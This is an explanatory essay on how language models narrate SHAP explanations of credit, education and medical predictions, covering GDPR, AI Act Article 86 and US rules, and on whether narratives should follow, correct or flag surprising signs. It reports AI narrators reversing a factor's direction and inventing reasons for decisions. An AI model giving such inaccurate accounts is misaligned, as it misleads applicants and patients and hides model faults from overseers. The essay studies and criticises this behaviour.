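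The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective 21 July. None of the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the notices, but one could affect narratives. It removed the provisions that supported claims against neutral practices that produce worse results for a protected group. The change probably makes it harder to challenge inequalities such as GPT-4o-mini's lower accuracy for women in German loan decisions under the regulation. A woman who received a false reason could still object that it was false.

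### The procedure actually applied

The leading European case also began with a credit check. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the customer's credit automatically and found it too weak. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached that result. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

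The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The court linked this right to the person's ability to contest the decision.

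The judgment doesn't mention reversed signs. But if the credit history counted in the applicant's favour in the model, a narrative that gives it as a ground for refusal can hardly be an explanation of the procedure actually applied. The same objection applies to an invented reason, such as Claude's remark about the borrower's "limited financial cushion".

The court also suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. To do this, the lender would have to rerun the model with a changed input, such as a loan of 18 months. That would be more useful than the SHAP table to an applicant who wants to know what to change, and the lender wouldn't have to rank any features.

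This right applies only to decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer seriously reviews each case, the right may not apply. However, the same court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, if they significantly affect a person in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that the annex includes credit scoring, education and employment. The lender, school or employer must give "clear and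 meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

Article 86 has no equivalent of the American phrase "actual reasons". The invented narrative would probably fail here too, because a false reason can hardly be a meaningful explanation of the decision. This is an inference from general wording, however. "Main elements" might not mean individual features. A lender could argue that the main elements were the predicted risk and the 25% threshold, and a court would have to decide whether naming those was enough.

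The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that it therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The article would probably matter most where a person makes the final decision with a model's help, such as a teacher assigning remedial classes.

Article 86's starting date is harder to pin down. Before the Act was amended in 2026, a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), keeps this as the general date. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not change its text. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte,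 in *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

On the plain wording, then, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. Two other provisions make this less useful to an applicant in December 2026:

- The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.
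- The amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this covers every credit model in use today, and it applies to the lenders that use such models as well as to their developers.

The recitals that explain the new dates don't mention Article 86, so they don't resolve either point. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for state schools. Until a court rules, the refused applicant has a much firmer claim under the GDPR.

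### What a reversed sign does to the applicant

A false reason can lead the applicant to the wrong remedy. Someone told that their credit history led to the refusal may spend a year trying to improve it, then apply for another 48-month loan and be refused again because of its length. The small models in Van den Bulck and colleagues presented favourable factors as unfavourable so often that such errors would not be rare if a small model wrote the explanations.

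Contesting the decision could also hurt the applicant. The applicant might persuade the lender to replace the "critical" entry with one that sounds better, but this would probably raise the predicted risk, because borrowers with that code were the safest in the German data. If the label is wrong, as it almost certainly was here, the lender should correct the label and leave the code as it is.

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct inaccuracies. An applicant could then find a wrong income or a "critical" entry for loans repaid on time. But if the only error is that the narrative reverses the direction of a factor's effect, the data would not reveal it, and the applicant would have no entry to dispute.

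To prove a reversal, the applicant needs the SHAP table or another run of the model, and the lender may call both trade secrets. In C-203/22 the Court of Justice ruled that secrecy does not automatically justify refusing an explanation. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge could therefore compare the SHAP table with the narrative even if the applicant never sees the table.

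## Should the narrative follow the sign, correct it, or do something else?

Even a lender that has to give its actual reasons must decide how to word a reason that looks wrong. There are four main answers, and the case of the student without family support shows how they differ:

| Answer | What happens to the surprising positive sign | Support in print |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | The narrative reports that the entry raised the predicted chance of passing | Several papers defend it |
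| Correct | The narrative reports that the entry lowered it | Some systems encourage it, but their designers don't argue for it |
| Follow and flag | The narrative reports the sign, limits it to the model and says that it is unexpected | Papers defend parts of it, but not the whole |
| Act before narrating | Someone investigates the sign before the student reads anything | Papers defend it, mostly for models rather than narratives |

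### Follow the sign

Van den Bulck and colleagues make the clearest case for following the sign. Most text from a language model has no reference to check it against, but a narrative can be checked against the SHAP table. They call the table a ground truth that the narrative must stay faithful to, so they count any departure from it as an error, even if it sounds reasonable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues similarly describe replacing a counterintuitive sign with the intuitive one as a type of hallucination, though they assume that the table is correct.

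The best argument for following the sign is that a surprising sign may be the only visible trace of a fault. When a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour in the German loan data, GPT-4o-mini never described the direction correctly. A bank using it would read only that critical histories counted against people, which would give it no reason to check the codes. Claude usually kept the sign, so a bank using it would see applicants apparently rewarded for bad credit.

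Even when a faithful narrative preserves evidence of a fault, someone still has to investigate it. Van den Bulck and colleagues noticed that the entry sounded unfavourable and used it to test the narrators, but kept the label, which was almost certainly wrong.

The main objection is that readers may take the sign as advice, even though it may be a poor guide to how the model would respond to a change. Musicco and colleagues try to prevent this with a reviewing agent. It checks that a narrative describes the model's behaviour rather than a cause or diagnosis, and that it gives no treatment or lifestyle advice. These rules are good, but a sentence can follow them and still mislead. For example, a student who reads that having no family support raised their predicted chance could conclude that they should give up that support.

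Günther and colleagues describe how easily a reader turns an explanation into a plan. In their example, a bank tells a 32-year-old loan applicant to raise their account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The applicant works out that with a slightly higher salary they could save $5,000 a year, and expects to get the loan at 34. This plan assumes that a $14,000 balance will still be enough when the applicant is two years older and earns more, which the bank never said.

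### Correct the sign

Asthma is the best case for correction. A pneumonia patient who reads that asthma lowered their risk of dying might wait too long before getting help. The patient will never use the model again but will go on living with asthma, so the truth about the illness seems more valuable to them than the truth about the model.

None of the systems discussed so far explicitly aims to correct the sign, but some designs reward correction. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It gives the narrator a hand-compiled knowledge base listing the usual direction of 18 predictors and typical danger thresholds. Ordinary code converts the SHAP signs into words before the narrator sees them, so the system is designed to keep the signs.

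However, the scoring favours common sense. One measure compares the narrative with the knowledge base and gives each feature 1 for agreement, 0.6 for partial agreement, 0.5 for a neutral mention and 0 for a contradiction. Suppose very low blood pressure lowered a patient's predicted risk. A narrative that reported this faithfully would get 0 for that feature, while one that mentioned blood pressure without a direction would get 0.5, and one that reversed the direction would get 1.

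The prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP, attribution or the model's internal mechanics. This makes the text easier for clinicians to read, but it removes the words that could show that a surprising claim is only about the model. The sample narrative links poor kidney function and low oxygen directly to the patient's risk of death, and ends with "actionable themes" such as closer monitoring. In such a text, a surprising SHAP sign would look like a medical fact.

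Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a second language model rate the narratives and a plain-text version of the SHAP values on a scale from 0 to 1, and no clinicians took part. The narratives scored much higher for plausibility (0.852 against 0.707) but about the same for faithfulness (0.761 against 0.753).

Correcting the sign fails because the narrator can't tell a wrong sign from one that is surprising but right. For the German borrower, a corrected sentence would read, "Your critical credit history counted against you." That would misstate the SHAP table and the model, and probably the borrower's history too. Critical histories are bad, as common sense suggests, but the label was wrong, and this borrower had apparently repaid every loan at the bank.

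Correcting the text also leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose a hospital sends an asthmatic patient home because the model predicted a low risk. A narrative that lists asthma as a danger gives the patient accurate information about asthma but misrepresents how the decision was made. It also makes the model look sound to the doctors who could have stopped using it.

### Follow the sign and flag it

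A flagged narrative gives the direction, makes clear that it applies to the model, and describes it as unexpected. If it offers a reason, it marks the reason as unverified.

Günther and colleagues defend the underlying principle that whoever provides an explanation should state what readers can and cannot conclude from it. One of their explanation cards is for a loan applicant without savings who was rejected by a decision tree trained on the corrected German data. The card suggests opening a savings account and building it up to 100 Deutsche Mark. It adds that this advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

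The condition about the checking account will puzzle most applicants. It still belongs on the card as a limit on the explanation, because someone saving for a loan could easily open a checking account. But the card doesn't describe the condition as odd or mention whether anyone has looked into it.

In He and Martens's paper, the coherence agent proposed the words "paradoxically" and "surprisingly", which flag the surprise but don't limit the claim to the model. He and Martens didn't test whether such words help readers.

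One objection to flags is their length, a problem Van den Bulck and colleagues found with Claude's disclaimers about race and gender. Law school narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without one. Flags would also take up space, but only in narratives with a surprising sign.

Flags could also reduce trust, because an applicant who reads that the lender can't explain one of its reasons may doubt the whole decision. Some doubt is reasonable if the lender doesn't know. It would be worse if flags led people to dismiss true reasons, and we can't tell from the existing reader studies whether they would.

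The most serious objection is that a narrator's flags may reflect its own biases. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used language models to classify financial data and compared their SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a tree-based model. The two sets of values agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50–60% of the time, barely better than chance. The paper suggests that the language models' explanations of their own decisions came from associations with the features' names rather than from patterns in the data.

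If a narrator flagged every disagreement of this kind, a narrative about four features would contain about two flags, and readers would soon ignore them. That estimate is probably too high, because the study compared classifiers and didn't prompt the language models to identify surprising effects. A narrator told to flag only very odd effects would presumably flag fewer.

Some groups could still see more flags than others. GPT-4o-mini predicted that short work experience would count against employees and would have flagged it as a surprise when it counted in their favour. Young employees had short experience far more often than older ones, so they would have read far more often that it unexpectedly helped them.

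A better approach is for people who know the field to write down each feature's expected direction before they see any SHAP values. The knowledge base in *NEURON* is a good model for such a list, because it cites medical papers for its thresholds. A program could then compare the list with the SHAP table and flag any disagreements. It would never flag features with no clear expected direction, such as how often a student goes out. The list could still contain prejudices, but people could read it and argue about it.

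### The family-support case in four versions

The student's entry and its positive sign come from He and Martens. The wording of these four versions is invented:

- **Reversed:** "You had no family support, which lowered your predicted chance of passing."
- **Rationalised:** "You had no family support, which raised your predicted chance of passing because it made you more independent."
- **Bare:** "You had no family support, which raised your predicted chance of passing."
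- **Flagged:** "You had no family support. In this model, that raised your predicted chance of passing compared with the average prediction. Our teachers would expect the opposite, and we have not found the reason. This does not mean that you would do better without help."

| Version | Clause | Is it supported? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | "You had no family support" | Yes, by the student's record |
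| Reversed | "which lowered your predicted chance of passing" | No, the SHAP value is positive |
| Rationalised | "which raised your predicted chance of passing" | Yes, by the SHAP table |
| Rationalised | "because it made you more independent" | No, nothing in the input concerns independence |
| Bare | "which raised your predicted chance of passing" | Yes, by the SHAP table |
| Flagged | "In this model, that raised your predicted chance of passing compared with the average prediction" | Yes, by the SHAP table |
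| Flagged | "Our teachers would expect the opposite" | Only if the school has asked them |
| Flagged | "we have not found the reason" | Only if someone has looked for it |
| Flagged | "This does not mean that you would do better without help" | Yes, because a SHAP value does not measure the effect of help |

A check of ranks, signs and values would reject only the reversed version. The rationalised version would pass, even though its invented reason could lead the student to refuse help. Every clause of the bare version is supported, but nothing in it would stop the student from deciding to refuse help.

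The flagged version is the best of the four for a student, but the narrator can't write all of it from a SHAP table, which doesn't show what the teachers expect or whether anyone has investigated. The school would have to supply that information, ideally as fixed sentences that the narrator copies. If nobody has investigated, the explanation should say "nobody has checked why". Later style edits should leave the fixed sentences unchanged.

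The flagged version is 44 words long and the bare one is 12. The extra 32 words take up about 13% of a 250-word narrative, which is acceptable for one surprising feature but too much for three.

The school might also suggest a reason, such as families stepping in when a student is already struggling. A teacher could use this suggestion, marked as untested, because they can ask when the help began. The student's version is better without it because it would be speculation about the student's own family.

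### Act before narrating

Investigating a surprising entry can remove the need to flag it, and may take less work than it seems because the same entry affects many people. In the Saudi data, 39 of the 100 sampled employees had narratives about the same surprising effect of one to five years of experience. A company could investigate that effect once and use the result in all 39 narratives.

The first steps are to check the labels, recalculate the SHAP values with a suitable baseline, refit the model and run it again with the entry changed. For numerical features, Günther and colleagues also take a group of similar people, change one feature for each person, and record how far the prediction moves. The largest and smallest changes form a band around the curve fitted to the SHAP values. If the band is narrow, the curve is a good guide to how the prediction responds to the feature. If it is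 wide, the provider should tell readers not to use the curve that way.

They also prove a result that links SHAP values to the model's behaviour. Suppose that, among similar people with the same value for a feature, its SHAP value has an average variance of at most ε, and that this holds for all d features. Then a model that adds up one term per feature can reproduce the predictions for these people with a mean squared error of at most:

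d² × ε

With 25 features and SHAP values that typically vary by one percentage point, ε is 0.01² = 0.0001, and the bound is 625 × 0.0001 = 0.0625. Its square root is 0.25, so the theorem allows a typical error of up to 25 percentage points. The actual error may be much smaller, so measuring it makes more sense than relying on the bound.

**Monotonic constraints** act on the model itself. They are set before training and require that the prediction never fall when a chosen feature rises and everything else stays the same. In a decision tree, the training program enforces this at each split. For example, it rejects a split on family support if the students with support have the lower pass rate. It also restricts later splits so they can't undo the required order. A forest averages its trees, so it satisfies the constraint if they all do.

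For a yes-or-no feature, the constraint also determines the sign of the marginal SHAP value. Each step of the calculation compares the output for a student without support with an average over students with and without it, keeping the other entries the same. The constraint prevents the output without support from being higher than that average, so the SHAP value for having no support can't be positive. The conditional SHAP value can still be positive, because it can include the effects of other features linked to support.

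The studies of narratives didn't test constrained models, so they didn't measure how much constraints reduce accuracy, but the imaginary school with 200 students shows how they can. There, 59% of students with family support passed, compared with 80% of those without it, because families mostly helped students who were struggling. A model with support as its only input would predict these two rates. With the constraint, its most accurate prediction is the overall pass rate of 69.5% for everyone, which raises its mean squared error from 0.201 to 0.212, or by about 5%.

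Even that small loss could matter a great deal to the students. Suppose the school offers extra classes to anyone whose predicted chance of passing is below 65%. Using the unconstrained model, it would offer them to all 100 students with family support, 41 of whom would otherwise fail, but using the constrained model, it would offer them to nobody. The surprising pattern was useful for finding students in difficulty, even though it gave no student a reason to turn down help.

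If the model also had data on which students were struggling, the constraint would not reduce its accuracy. Support goes with a higher pass rate both among struggling students and among the others, so the most accurate predictions already satisfy the constraint. A constraint therefore reduces accuracy least when the model has the information that explains the surprising sign, and a large drop in accuracy suggests that some of this information is missing.

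A constraint can also hide a problem without solving it. In the invented asthma figures, 20% of asthmatic patients would have died without intensive care, while the death rate for all pneumonia patients was 11%. If asthma were the model's only input and the constraint stopped asthma from lowering the predicted risk, the model would predict 11% for everyone, which is still far below 20%. Asthma would have a SHAP value of zero, so the narrative would probably stop mentioning it, and a doctor would lose the clue that something was wrong.

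**Editing the model** can go further than a constraint. Caruana's team proposed redrawing the asthma term in their pneumonia model so that asthma raised the predicted risk. But the records contain only patients who received the usual care, so whoever edits the term must find the correct effect size elsewhere. Editing is also practical only in models where each feature has its own term. A random forest, for example, spreads a feature's effect over hundreds of trees.

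Choosing a model that people can inspect and edit can reduce accuracy. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, logistic regression was easy to edit but clearly less accurate than the neural networks. That gap came from using a simpler model, not from editing it, and it may be much smaller in other projects.

**Withholding the explanation** allows time to investigate, but it can harm the applicant if the decision stands in the meantime. A refused borrower who is waiting for the reasons can't contest them or correct a mistake, and the lender may be breaking the law. It is better to delay the decision too, at least when the surprising feature could have changed the outcome.

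Acting first is generally risky because developers may adjust a model until its explanations look sensible and then stop. This would again be silent correction, but in the model instead of the text. Developers should therefore record every surprising sign they remove, what they found, and how the change affected the predictions.

### What to write, and for whom

The right choice depends on the reader, because a developer can repair the model, a professional can overrule it, and the affected person can usually do neither. But every reader should be told the same direction for each feature's effect, or a borrower and a loan officer could end up arguing about different reasons. Musicco and colleagues follow this rule by writing separate narratives for patients, clinicians and data scientists from one fixed record of the prediction and its SHAP values.

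Before anyone writes a narrative, a program should compare the SHAP table with the list of expected directions. Where they disagree, the developer should check the entry, and the result determines what each reader gets:

| Result of the checks | Developer | Professional | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label, baseline or calculation is wrong | Repairs it and recalculates the table | Gets a warning, then the new table | Gets the narrative after the repair, and a review of any decision it affected |
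| The sign flips when the model is refitted | Gets the share of refits with each sign | Gets a warning that the direction is unreliable | Gets no claim about this feature; if it may have decided the case, a person reviews the decision first |
| The sign is stable, but changing the entry moves the prediction the unexpected way for this sign | Gets both results | Gets both results, with an explanation of the difference | Gets the result of the change, in plain words |
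| The sign is stable and the change agrees with it, but nobody knows the cause | Gets the bare sign and a task to investigate | Gets the flagged version, with possible reasons marked as untested | Gets the flagged version without possible reasons |
| Someone has established the cause | Records the evidence | Gets the sign and the cause | Gets the sign and the cause in one or two sentences |

For the student without family support, the school would first check the code for the entry and refit the forest. It would then change "no" to "yes" and run the forest again. If the prediction rose, the narrative could say, "With family support, your predicted chance would have been higher." If the prediction fell, the student would get the flagged version until the school found the cause.

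Some schools and lenders buy their models and can't refit them. They can still check the labels, and can often run the model with one entry changed. If they can't do even that, the flagged version should include a note that nobody has checked the reason. The narrator should never add its own explanation instead.

The wording for affected people also has to be simple. Musicco and colleagues left the numerical values out of their patient narratives, but the text still had an average reading level of about grade 12, the last year of American high school. Many patients would not understand a flag written at that level. "We did not expect this, and we do not know why it happened" would be easier to understand than a sentence about unverified attributions.

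For a few predictions, careful wording does not make the model safe to use. If a doctor sends an asthmatic patient home because the pneumonia model predicts low risk, the patient may die, however well the narrative flags the sign. The hospital should stop using the model for these patients until someone repairs it.
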